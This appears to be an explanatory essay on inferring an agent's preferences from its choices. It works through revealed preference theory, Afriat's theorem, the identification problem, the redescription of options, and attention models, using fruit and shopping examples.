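# Inferring an agent's preferences from its choices, and the prior knowledge this requires

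## What does it mean to infer a preference from a choice?

Preference inference is the attempt to use some of an agent's choices to work out how it ranks its options. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Economists infer preferences from purchases, political scientists from roll-call votes, and machine learning researchers from recordings of behaviour. In some philosophical arguments, the agent is a supposed creator of the world, and the world is its only visible choice.

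Most of the formal theory comes from economics. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, which began revealed preference theory. Philosophers still dispute whether preferences are states of mind, but the definitions below work on either view.

Inferring a preference from a choice is difficult because the choice also depends on what options the person had, what she believed about them and how she makes decisions. An observer who sees only the choice has to make assumptions about these other causes, and different assumptions can lead to different inferred preferences.

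### Orderings and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, in which an agent prefers X to Y. A preference ordering extends such comparisons to a ranking of all the options from best to worst, with no ties if the ordering is strict. The ordering must be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

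Real people's preferences may not be complete or transitive. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. An old example against transitivity uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the first to the last. Many economists nonetheless treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and attribute such cases to people's limited ability to tell options apart.

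Transitivity helps an observer by reducing the number of possible preferences to consider. With an apple, a banana and a cherry, and no ties, each of the three pairs can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns of preference. Transitivity rules out the two that run in a circle (apple over banana, banana over cherry, cherry over apple, and the reverse), which leaves six orderings. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, but only 3,628,800 orderings.

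A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a preferred option gets a higher number. Every complete and transitive ordering of finitely many options has one, but some orderings of infinitely many options do not. The standard example is an agent who ranks bundles by the amount of one good and looks at a second good only to break ties. When an ordering has a utility function, it has many. If someone ranks apple over banana over cherry, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order. So even a complete record of her choices among the three fruits would not show how much more she likes the apple than the other two.

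### From preferences to choices

Predicting a choice from a preference ordering also requires a menu and a decision rule. The menu is the set of options the agent chooses from, and the decision rule is the procedure that turns the agent's preferences and beliefs into a choice. The simplest rule is to take the best option on the menu. The ordering, the menu and the rule together determine the predicted choice, and working out that prediction is the forward problem.

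When the agent does not know what an option will bring, the usual rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total:

EU(option) = p₁·u(outcome 1) + p₂·u(outcome 2) + …

Frank Ramsey pioneered the use of choices between gambles to measure utility in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. If an agent maximises expected utility, her choices between gambles depend on the gaps between her utilities as well as their order. Suppose she can have either a banana for certain or a coin toss that yields an apple or a cherry. If her utilities for apple, banana and cherry are 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the banana, so she is indifferent. If they are 100, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility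 of 50.5 and she takes it, although she ranks the fruits in the same order. An observer who knows the probabilities, and knows that the agent maximises expected utility, can use such choices to measure the gaps. Only the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as with a temperature scale, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no choice.

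### From one apple back to an ordering

The inverse problem is to infer an agent's preferences from its choice. An ordering rationalises a choice if an agent with that ordering could have made the choice using the assumed decision rule. Suppose someone takes an apple, and all the observer knows about her tastes is that she has one of the six strict orderings. How much her choice reveals about her preferences depends on what the observer assumes about the rest of the situation.

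| Ordering, best first | All three on offer, she takes the best | All three on offer, she takes the best or the worst | The apple may have been the only fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, banana, cherry | fits | fits | fits |
| apple, cherry, banana | fits | fits | fits |
| banana, apple, cherry | does not fit | does not fit | fits |
| cherry, apple, banana | does not fit | does not fit | fits |
| banana, cherry, apple | does not fit | fits | fits |
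| cherry, banana, apple | does not fit | fits | fits |

In each of the following cases, the observer sees her take the apple. If all three fruits were on offer and she takes the best, two of the six possible orderings remain, both with apple on top. If she might take either the best or the worst, four remain, and the observer has learned only that apple is not in the middle. If the apple may have been the only fruit on offer, all six remain.

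Counting the candidate preferences that survive a choice is a crude measure, because some may be more plausible than others. A prior gives each candidate a probability before the observer sees the choice. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability of the observed choice if that candidate is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they sum to one.

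Suppose an observer gives each of the six orderings a prior of 1/6 and assumes that she takes the fruit she likes best from those on offer. The observer also thinks there is an even chance, whatever her tastes, that the bowl held only the apple rather than all three fruits. If apple is her favourite, as it is in two of the orderings, she is certain to take it. In the other four, she takes it with probability 1/2, since she does so only when there is nothing else. Seeing her take the apple therefore raises the probability that it is her favourite from 1/3 to 1/2. The choice is some evidence about her tastes even though it rules out none of the orderings, and the size of the shift depends on the observer's guess about the bowl. An observer who was nearly certain that the bowl held only the apple would keep the probability close to 1/3.

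### Too few observations, or the wrong kind

Now suppose all three fruits are on offer again, but the person occasionally slips. She takes her favourite with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. Seeing her take an apple once raises the probability that apple is her favourite from 1/3 to 0.8. Repeated observations reduce this kind of uncertainty further. If she takes an apple from three full bowls in a row, and her slips are independent, the probability reaches 0.996.

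Under this assumption about slips, her choices from a full bowl can't show whether she prefers banana to cherry. Apple-banana-cherry and apple-cherry-banana predict the same choices, including the same slips, so the two orderings will remain equally probable, as they were at the start, even after a thousand more full bowls. Her choice from a bowl with only a banana and a cherry would help. If we instead assumed that she slips to her second favourite more often than to her last, her slips from full bowls would gradually reveal whether she prefers banana or cherry.

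In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans divided inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and the second goes from that distribution to the behaviour behind it. Small samples make the first step less reliable, but the second can fail even when the observer knows the distribution perfectly. Manski stresses in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that more data of the same kind does not help when the second step fails, though stronger assumptions can.

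Preferences are identifiable if no two different candidates predict the same choices in the setting observed. They are partially identified if the data exclude some candidates but leave more than one. Lewbel (2018), who surveys the uses of these terms in *The Identification Zoo*, starts with everything that unlimited data of a given type could show, then looks for the candidates consistent with it. He illustrates partial identification with household budgets. If an observer knows only the average share that households spend on food, say 30 per cent, the share they spend on clothing could be anywhere from zero to 70 per cent. A larger survey of food spending would not narrow that range.

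Both definitions are relative to a list of candidates. Suppose the person never slips, takes an apple from the full bowl, and then takes the banana when only banana and cherry are left. If an observer's list includes only people who take what they like best, one ordering remains: apple, banana, cherry. If the list also includes people who always take what they like least, the reverse ordering remains too. These two candidates would make the same choice from every menu, so an observer with the longer list could not tell them apart by watching her choose again.

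*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) makes the need for such a list explicit. An observer, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, a series of pairs of options and sees which option he takes from each pair. Since Bob has to take one even when he likes both equally, his choice of x over y shows only that he likes x at least as much as y. Indifference between all the options is therefore consistent with anything Bob might do. The fruit example avoided this problem by assuming strict orderings. If ties are allowed, there are thirteen possible orderings of three fruits. Six of them are consistent with choosing an apple from a full bowl, and one of those six is complete indifference, which no later choice can rule out.

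Alice therefore has to restrict the preferences she considers. Chambers and colleagues mainly use local strictness, which requires that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x is strictly preferred to some option very close to y. This rules out complete indifference. Together with some technical conditions, local strictness guarantees that as Alice adds well-chosen pairs, any sequence of preferences that fits her data converges on Bob's true one. The paper also proves a similar result for a Bob who makes mistakes, provided that whenever he prefers one option in a pair, he takes it more than half the time, but the method would fail if he reliably took the worse option.

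*Preference Identification* (2018), an early version of the paper, also argues that a large but finite set of choices may approximate a preference badly even where an infinite set would determine it exactly. So even when a preference is identifiable, an observer's estimate may still be far from it after a million observations.

### What the observer has to supply

Lewbel notes that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. A model for inferring preferences has five parts: the menu, how the agent itself describes the options, its beliefs, its decision rule, and how stable its preferences are from one choice to the next.

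In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the options, but elsewhere the observer usually sees a shelf or a catalogue and has to guess which items the agent noticed, could afford or thought were available. The observer can't infer that the agent preferred its choice to an option it never considered, however prominent that option looks to someone else.

Even when the menu is settled, the agent and the observer may describe its options differently. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, and picks A. An observer concludes that the person thinks A is the better candidate. But the person ignored the contents and prefers whichever file is on top, so the choice reveals a preference about position. A related case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy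 concerds a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last fruit in the basket, but takes one when there is also an orange. She seems to reverse herself if the option she declined is described as "an apple", but not if it is described as "the last piece of fruit", which she left out of politeness. The observer can't tell which description to use from the record of what she took.

When an agent is unsure what an option will bring, her choice depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences. Suppose the coin toss is replaced with a closed box that holds either an apple or a cherry, and someone takes the box rather than a banana. If her utilities for apple, banana and cherry are 3, 2 and 1, she must think an apple more likely than not. If they are 10, 2 and 1, she only has to think the probability of an apple is above one in nine. Her choice is therefore consistent with either a mild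 taste for apples and confidence that the box holds one, or a strong taste and doubt. Economists commonly deal with this by assuming what the agent expects. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends asking people for their probabilities instead, which means collecting data other than choices.

The decision rule is perhaps the easiest of the five to overlook, because "she took it, so she wanted it" hardly sounds like an assumption. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person whose happiness a perfect instrument could measure, and who behaves so as to minimise it because of a fault in his "operating system" or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent and fit the maximisation of a preference ordering, but that ordering is the opposite of what he wants.

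Less extreme rules also mislead observers. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a traveller who first strikes out any resort if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then compares the rest. Suppose that in the second stage he ranks resort c above a and a above b, but b has more stars than c and costs less. From all three he picks a, because c is struck out. From a and c alone he picks c. An observer who assumes that he always takes the best on the list must conclude that a is better than c and that c is better than a. Knowing that he decides in two stages lets the observer make sense of both choices and, with enough of them, reconstruct what he strikes out and how he ranks what is left.

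An observer who combines choices made at different times has to assume that the agent's preferences are stable. If someone takes an apple over a banana on Monday and a banana over a cherry on Tuesday, the observer can conclude that she prefers apples to cherries only by assuming that her preferences are transitive and that her Monday ordering lasted until Tuesday. Tastes do change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar, and that people pick up habits and imitate those around them. Some theorists reply that such changes are superficial and that the underlying preferences stay fixed. This reply preserves the inference by treating an apple when hungry and an apple after lunch as different options, but the observer then needs to know how hungry she was on each day. If her preferences may change freely between choices, each choice can reflect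 a different ordering, and the observer can't use Monday's choice to interpret Tuesday's.

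## What do choices show when the options are known and the agent never errs?

Suppose an observer knows exactly which options an agent had, the agent always chooses an option she likes at least as much as any other, and her tastes don't change between choices. Economists have mostly studied this case with shoppers, because a shopper's options are simply the combinations of goods she can afford, given prices and her budget. Even under these conditions, the agent's choices usually fit more than one preference ordering, and the observer needs further assumptions to decide between them.

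### Samuelson's programme

When Samuelson proposed his theory in 1938, economists explained demand by utility functions that they could not measure. He wanted to start from purchases instead. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had made her better off. Sometimes this is easy. If she can still afford what she bought before but now buys something else, she is at least as well off as she was. Samuelson argued that three postulates about behaviour could support the whole theory of the consumer. Wong's *New theory* recounts that Samuelson soon claimed the resulting theory included "all the elements of the previous analysis".

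The best known of his conditions is the weak axiom of revealed preference. It applies to bundles, which are lists of quantities. For example, (4, 2) means four kilos of apples and two of bananas. If someone buys bundle x when y would have cost the same or less, she reveals that she likes x at least as much as y. If y would have cost strictly less, she reveals that she strictly prefers x. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) gives a version of the weak axiom under which, if one purchase reveals that she likes x at least as much as y, no other purchase can reveal that she strictly prefers y to x.

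Suppose a shopper has 10 euros. When apples cost 2 euros a kilo and bananas cost 1, she spends all of it on 4 kilos of apples and 2 of bananas. Later, apples cost 1 euro and bananas cost 2, and she spends all 10 euros on 2 kilos of apples and 4 of bananas. Each time, the bundle she bought on the other occasion would have cost only 8 euros, so her choices violate the weak axiom.

The conflict comes from the 2 euros she would have had left over. At the earlier prices she could have bought (3, 4) for exactly 10 euros. Since she took (4, 2), she likes it at least as much as (3, 4). If she prefers more fruit to less, she also likes (3, 4) more than (2, 4), so she likes (4, 2) more than (2, 4). At the later prices she could have bought (4, 3), and the same reasoning shows that she likes (2, 4) more than (4, 2). No preference ordering contains both rankings. Since we have ruled out slips and hidden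 options, her tastes must have changed, or she doesn't always want more fruit, or she doesn't choose what she likes best.

This argument assumes what economists call local non-satiation, meaning that for every bundle, there is another very close to it that is strictly better. Without some such restriction, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), complete indifference would fit any set of purchases, just as it fits anything Bob does. So the observer can't even detect a contradiction without assuming something about what the shopper likes.

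Comparing purchases two at a time misses some contradictions. Suppose a shopper has 2 euros a day to spend, and the prices per kilo change as follows.

| Day | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | a kilo of apples |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | a kilo of bananas |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | a kilo of cherries |

On Monday she could have bought a kilo of bananas for less, so she reveals a strict preference for apples over bananas. On Tuesday she reveals a strict preference for bananas over cherries, and on Wednesday for cherries over apples. No two of these days conflict. On Tuesday she couldn't afford a kilo of apples, so buying bananas doesn't contradict Monday's choice. But the three preferences together form a circle. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out circles of any length. If a chain of purchases reveals that x is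 at least as good as z, no purchase may reveal that z is strictly better than x.

### What Afriat's theorem constructs

A shopper who always buys the best bundle she can afford, and whose preferences are locally non-satiated, can't violate GARP, because a violation would make some bundle strictly better than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some preference ordering rationalises all of them. There is always such an ordering with a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing (more of any good raises it) and concave (the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities).

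The theorem applies to goods that the shopper can buy in any quantity, at a price per unit that doesn't depend on how much she buys. It also assumes that her budget equals what she spends, which Echenique notes is sometimes questionable. If the goods aren't divisible, she can violate GARP without making a mistake. Suppose she is indifferent between an apple and a banana, and 50 cents of change buys nothing she wants. She might buy the apple for 2 euros when a banana costs 1.50, and the next day buy the banana for 2 euros when an apple costs 1.50. Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Matthew Polisson and John Quah that rules out such mistake-free violations if the shopper can spend her change on at least one divisible good, even one that the observer doesn't see.

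Afriat's proof also gives the observer a way to build a utility function. For each purchase t, let x_t be the bundle she bought and p_t the prices. The observer looks for a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t · (cost of x_s at prices p_t − cost of x_t at prices p_t)

These are linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly, and they have a solution exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP. The utility of any bundle x is then

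U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of u_t + λ_t · (cost of x at prices p_t − cost of x_t at prices p_t)

Each purchase t gives an upper bound on the utility of a bundle x. The bound is u_t, the utility of the bundle x_t that she bought, plus λ_t for every euro more that x would have cost, or minus λ_t for every euro less. Any bundle she could have afforded at purchase t cost no more than x_t, so its utility is at most u_t. The inequalities ensure that the utility of x_t is exactly u_t, so she could not have bought a better bundle.

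### Why passing the test leaves many preferences

Now suppose the shopper with 10 euros buys (2, 6) when apples cost 2 and bananas cost 1, and (6, 2) when apples cost 1 and bananas cost 2. Each purchase costs 10 euros, and the other bundle would have cost 14 at the same prices, so she never had a choice between the two. Her purchases satisfy GARP, but only because neither reveals anything about how she ranks the two bundles.

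Afriat's construction shows how much freedom remains. If we set both λ's to 1, the inequalities require only that the utilities of the two bundles differ by no more than 4. Writing a for kilos of apples and b for kilos of bananas, the observer can choose any of these functions:

| U(2, 6) | U(6, 2) | Utility function | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | smaller of 2a + b − 10 and a + 2b − 10 | indifferent |
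| 3 | 0 | smaller of 2a + b − 7 and a + 2b − 10 | (2, 6) better |
| 0 | 3 | smaller of 2a + b − 10 and a + 2b − 7 | (6, 2) better |

All three rationalise both purchases, but they imply different choices if someone offered her the two bundles side by side. The same thing happens whenever the data don't reveal how a pair of bundles ranks. An appendix to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that if no purchase or chain of purchases reveals that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y, some preference that fits all the data ranks y strictly above x. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020), which uses Afriat's theorem to infer the aims of radar systems, therefore treats the result as a set of utility functions.

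A further purchase can shrink the set, even if it involves neither of the bundles being compared. Suppose apples cost 1 euro and bananas 3, and the shopper spends 15 euros on (3, 4). At those prices (6, 2) would have cost 12, so she strictly prefers (3, 4) to (6, 2). When she bought (2, 6) for 10 euros, (3, 4) would also have cost 10, so she likes (2, 6) at least as much as (3, 4). Therefore she prefers (2, 6) to (6, 2), although the observer has never seen her buy one when she could afford the other.

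But some preferences remain indistinguishable however many such purchases the observer sees. Consider a shopper who dislikes mixing fruit and whose utility is a² + b². She always spends everything on the cheaper fruit, and if the prices are equal she picks one of them. A shopper with utility a + b also buys only the cheaper fruit, and at equal prices she doesn't mind how she divides her money, so she might spend it all on one. Every purchase by the first shopper therefore fits the second shopper's utility function too. A choice between five kilos of each fruit and nine kilos of bananas alone would distinguish them, but no budget with fixed prices per kilo offers only those two options. The first shopper would take the bananas (81 against 50), and the second would take the mixture (10 against 9).

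This follows from Afriat's theorem. Any purchases that satisfy GARP fit a concave utility function, so purchases can never show that a shopper's true utility is not concave. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) cites a proof by Philip Reny that even an infinite list of purchases satisfying GARP fits a preference with no dislike of mixtures. An observer could get further by learning every bundle that the shopper would have accepted, as Marcel Richter assumed in a 1966 theorem, but a till receipt records only the bundle she bought. At equal prices, the shopper who dislikes mixing would accept only apples or only bananas, while the other would accept any combination that used up her money.

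### How many choices are enough?

An observer who controls which options are offered can learn an agent's full ranking of n options from n − 1 choices, provided the ranking has no ties. The observer offers her all n options, removes the one she takes, offers the rest, and continues until she has chosen between the last two. The order in which she takes the options is her preference ordering, with the one left over ranked last.

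No method can guarantee learning the agent's full ordering of ten options with fewer than nine menus. To learn whether the agent prefers her fourth favourite to her fifth, the observer needs a menu that contains both of them and none of her top three. On any other menu, she would make the same choice if those two options swapped places in her ordering. Each menu can therefore settle the order of only one pair of neighbours in the ordering, and ten options have nine such pairs. To finish in nine menus, the observer also has to use each answer to design the next menu. If the observer can offer only two options at a time, at least 22 questions are needed, because 21 answers have only 2,097,152 possible patterns, fewer than the 3,628,800 possible orderings.

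An observer who only watches has to wait for the right menus to appear. Suppose the agent faces one pair a day, drawn at random from the 45 possible pairs of ten options. The observer would wait about 127 days on average to see all nine pairs of options that are adjacent in the agent's ranking. If just one of those pairs never comes up, two orderings will fit everything the agent does. If the agent's favourite is on every menu, the observer learns which option it is but nothing about the other nine, which leaves 362,880 possible orderings.

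### Infinitely many options

When the options are sums of money or bundles of divisible goods, there are infinitely many of them, so no finite number of choices covers them all. An observer who asks about enough options, spread closely enough, might still be able to infer the agent's other preferences. Chambers and colleagues study this problem with Alice as the observer and Bob as the agent.

Suppose Bob's options are sums of money from nothing up to 1 euro, and he always prefers the larger sum. Alice can go wrong if she asks about many pairs but never offers him exactly nothing. After any finite number of questions, she has offered some smallest sum, perhaps 1 cent. She can then fit his answers with a utility function that starts at 1 for no money, falls to 0 at half a cent, and climbs steadily back to 1 at 1 euro. This function correctly ranks every sum she has asked about, but it gives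 getting nothing the same utility as getting 1 euro. If she then offers smaller sums, she can move the dip closer to zero and fit the new answers too.

*Preference Identification* contains a much worse case. Whatever continuous preference Bob has, at each stage of the experiment Alice can choose a preference that fits all his answers so far, but these preferences can still converge to indifference between everything.

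After each question, Alice divides the range of options into short intervals, each containing at most one option she has offered. She then draws a continuous utility curve that takes values between 0 and 1 at the offered options, in the order Bob's answers require, and swings up to 2 and down to −2 elsewhere in each interval. She makes the intervals shorter as she asks more questions. Eventually there are sums of money very close to 20 cents with utilities of 2 and −2, and the same is true near 80 cents. In the limit, 20 cents is therefore at least as good as 80 cents and 80 cents at least as good as 20 cents, and the same holds for every other pair of sums.

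Alice's curves never misrank a pair once she has asked about it. They do misrank options in between, and some of these always remain, however many questions she asks. Under the paper's definition of convergence, two preferences are close when they rank nearby options in similar ways. This is a reasonable standard for an observer who wants to predict choices she hasn't yet seen, since she will rarely see exactly the same pair again.

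Alice would not have this problem if she knew how Bob ranked all the options in an infinite set that came arbitrarily close to every sum of money. Continuity would then determine the rest of his preference. Continuity means that if Bob prefers x to y, he also prefers anything close enough to x to anything close enough to y. *Preference Identification* describes a way to get such a set of answers from a single choice, based on a procedure that economists attribute to Maurice Allais. Alice numbers the pairs of options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Bob announces what he would take from each. She then draws pair k with probability 1/2ᵏ and gives him what he announced for it. Since any pair might come up, he has a reason to answer every question truthfully. In theory, his one choice among complete lists of answers reveals his whole preference, but nobody can actually announce infinitely many answers.

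### The assumptions that restore convergence

*Preference Identification* proves that finite experiments can bring Alice arbitrarily close to Bob's preference over bundles of goods if that preference is continuous and strictly monotone. Strictly monotone means that he strictly prefers any bundle with more of every good. Alice must also fit his answers using only preferences with these properties. If her questions eventually come close to every bundle and cover every pair of the bundles she uses, any sequence of preferences she fits will converge to Bob's true one.

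Monotonicity works because it extends each answer to other bundles. Suppose Bob takes (2, 6) over (6, 2). If he prefers more fruit to less, he must also prefer (3, 7) to (5, 1). The same holds for any pair in which one bundle has more of everything than (2, 6) and the other has less of everything than (6, 2). Monotonicity also rules out Alice's wild curves, because a curve that swings down as the quantities rise would mean that Bob sometimes prefers less. As Alice asks more questions, Bob's answers settle more comparisons, until only one preference is consistent with them.

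The restriction on Bob's preferences can leave little for his choices to reveal. When the options are sums of money, strict monotonicity leaves exactly one ordering, in which more is always better, so Alice doesn't need to ask Bob anything. With two goods, she can infer from strict monotonicity that Bob prefers (3, 7) to (2, 6), and she needs his choices only to learn how much of one good he would give up for the other.

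Both assumptions are prior knowledge about Bob's ordering, because Alice can't get them from his answers. The curves that lead to total indifference fit every answer he has given, so she can reject them only on the basis of what she believed about his tastes before the experiment. Bob could refute monotonicity by choosing a bundle with less of everything, but no finite number of answers can establish it. A finite experiment can't even refute continuity. The agent who ranks bundles by the amount of one good and uses the other only to break ties does not have a continuous preference, but a continuous utility function such as 1,000,000·a + b will fit any finite list of her choices if the coefficient of a is large enough.

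Alice assumes that Bob has a continuous and strictly monotone preference. *Preference Identification* shows that if he doesn't, either a finite number of his answers will rule out every such preference, or the set of those that still fit will shrink towards a single limit. That limit may not be a proper ordering, because indifference in it may not be transitive. Even if Bob does have such a preference, his utility function is harder to recover than the preference itself. Any preferences Alice fits to his answers will converge to his, but the utility functions she uses to represent them may not converge unless she selects them carefully.

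Monotonicity is easy to accept for money or food, because almost everyone prefers more to less. Chambers and colleagues describe it as a universal ordering that every individual in the population shares. People don't agree this way about other options. *Preference Identification* gives the example of places at different schools, where monotonicity would require all families to rank the schools in the same way. An observer who assumed this would be assuming how a particular family ranks the schools, which is what the observer wants to find out.

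In that case, Alice can offer the family lotteries over school places and assume that the family maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all the schools. Chambers and colleagues show that the preferences that fit the family's choices will then converge to its true preference as Alice observes more choices, even without an agreed ranking of schools. But Alice now relies on the assumption that the family maximises expected utility, and she has to know the probabilities in each lottery.

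## What if the observer does not know which options the agent saw?

Alice knew what Bob had turned down because she had offered it to him. Most observers have to guess what the agent turned down, and their guess affects what they infer, because a choice is evidence only of how much the agent likes the chosen option compared with the rejected ones. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) imagine a woman who orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie. If hers was the only box with an aubergine sandwich, she may have a strong taste for aubergine. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie. If every box had an aubergine sandwich, her order is no evidence of whether she likes aubergine.

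An observer who misdescribes the options, or counts some that the agent never noticed, can infer the opposite of what the agent prefers.

### When an extra option changes the choice

The polite dinner guest who declined the last apple would have taken one if there had been two. Similarly, you might accept an invitation to tea from someone you barely know rather than go home, but go home if he offered you a choice of tea or cocaine.

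Both examples come from Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Sen, an economist, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In each example, the person takes x from a menu of x and y, but takes y once z joins the menu. Nobody who maximises a fixed ordering would do this, provided that x and y stay the same when the menu changes, as Hudík notes in *When x Becomes xү*. In these examples, they arguably change. The second apple makes it polite to take one, and the offer of cocaine changes what you believe about your host, and so what you expect from having tea with him.

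### Redescribing the options

The philosopher John Broome examined this kind of reply in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his argument, which concerns a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home, so his choices run in a circle. But Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Nobody would call him a coward for staying at home instead of visiting Rome. If these are two different ways of staying at home, his ordering is transitive:

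home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (instead of mountaineering)

Broome objects that this method can make any choices consistent. Suppose the observer includes the alternative in the description of every option, as Maurice does with staying at home. The three pairs then contain six different options, each appearing in only one pair. Whatever Maurice chooses from the three pairs, his choices fit exactly 90 of the 720 strict orderings of those six options. Transitivity ruled out two of the eight possible patterns of choice when there were three options, but it rules out none when there are six. The choices also become useless for prediction. If visiting Rome when both alternatives are available is yet another option, the observer has never seen Maurice choose or reject it.

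Broome therefore wants to limit redescription. He suggests counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no rational ground for a preference. Either way, we have to decide whether the fear of looking like a coward is a good enough reason for a preference before we can say whether Maurice is consistent. Broome uses this to argue against the view, associated with David Hume, that any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the agent's other preferences.

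An observer who wants to know what Maurice prefers needs a principle about which differences matter to him, whether or not they ought to. The observer doesn't need to settle whether Maurice is rational, because people's choices reflect what they care about, even when it is odd. The philosopher James Dreier's reply to Broome comes closer to providing such a principle. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers staying at home instead of visiting Rome to going mountaineering. If he does, the distinction between the two ways of staying at home matters to him. But Maurice can never face that choice, because he can stay at home instead of visiting Rome only when Rome is the alternative. The observer could ask him about it, but could never learn the answer by watching him.

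Mamou objects that Dreier's question may pick out the wrong distinction. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves Rome, so she prefers it to mountaineering. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. For her, Rome is the option that counts as two, depending on whether she could have stayed at home.

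Offering all three options together might help the observer tell Maurice from Mauricette. If Maurice feels like a coward at home whenever he could have gone mountaineering, he will go to Rome. If Mauricette gets homesick in Rome whenever she could have stayed at home, she will go mountaineering. But the observer can interpret these choices only by already suspecting cowardice in Maurice and homesickness in Mauricette, and by assuming that these feelings carry over to the larger menu. According to Mamou, standard decision theory presupposes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether a given description does so. Hudík says that choice theorists have mostly relied on intuition to decide when an option stays the same from one menu to the next.

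### Options the agent never noticed

Even if the observer describes every option correctly, the agent may have overlooked some of them. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study an agent who takes the best option among those she notices. If the observer knows nothing about her attention, her choices reveal nothing about her preferences, because she may have noticed only what she took. The paper therefore adds one assumption, which is that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. Writing Γ(S) for the options she notices on menu S, the assumption is:

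if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S)

This is true of a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results, since removing something from the second page leaves the first page as it was. It is also true of someone who doesn't know that a particular computer exists. It can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing one overlooked product might make another easier to spot.

With this assumption, the observer can sometimes infer that the agent noticed an option she rejected. Suppose someone makes the following choices from four bowls of fruit. The last two columns give two of the possible explanations.

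| In the bowl | She takes | What she notices if she ranks cherry, apple, banana | What she notices if she ranks apple, banana, cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, banana, cherry | apple | apple, banana | all three |
| apple, banana | apple | both | both |
| banana, cherry | banana | banana | both |
| apple, cherry | cherry | both | cherry |

Her choices from the pairs form a cycle, like Maurice's. But removing the banana from the full bowl changes her choice from apple to cherry. If she hadn't noticed the banana, removing it wouldn't have changed which fruit she noticed, and she would still have taken the apple. So she must have noticed the banana and taken the apple over it, which means she prefers apples to bananas. That leaves three of the six strict orderings, with apple above banana and cherry first, second or last.

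In general, if removing y from a menu changes the agent's choice from x to something else, she prefers x to y. The observer can infer further preferences from these by transitivity. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that nothing else follows from the choices, because every ordering that respects these preferences fits the data under some pattern of attention. If the inferred preferences form a cycle, the data contradict the model, because no ordering fits them under any pattern of attention that satisfies the assumption.

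Under this model, an agent whose choices are perfectly consistent reveals nothing about her preferences. If her choices satisfy the weak axiom, removing an option she rejected never changes what she takes. She may be comparing everything on the menu, or she may be noticing only the option she takes, in which case her preferences could be anything. The observer needs more information to tell which. For example, if the observer knows that she always notices at least two options, her choices from pairs reveal her whole ordering, because she must notice both options in each pair. Eye-tracking could also show which options she looked at.

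An observer who assumes the agent saw every option can infer the reverse of its preferences. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket with four products and a customer who visits only the front aisle. She likes A best, then B, C and D. The front aisle has room for two products, and the shop always puts C and D there when it has them. With all four in stock, she takes C. When D sells out, B moves to the front and she takes B. When C sells out as well, A moves to the front and she takes A.

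B and D come in boxes too large to share an aisle, so B is never at the front while the shop has D. The customer therefore never takes B when D is in stock, and when those are the only two products, she takes D. An observer who assumed she had seen both would wrongly conclude she prefers D to B. Under the attention model, she must prefer C to D, because removing D changed her choice from C to B. Removing C then changed her choice from B to A, so she prefers B to C, and therefore B to D. Her choices don't reveal where A, her favourite, belongs in the ordering.

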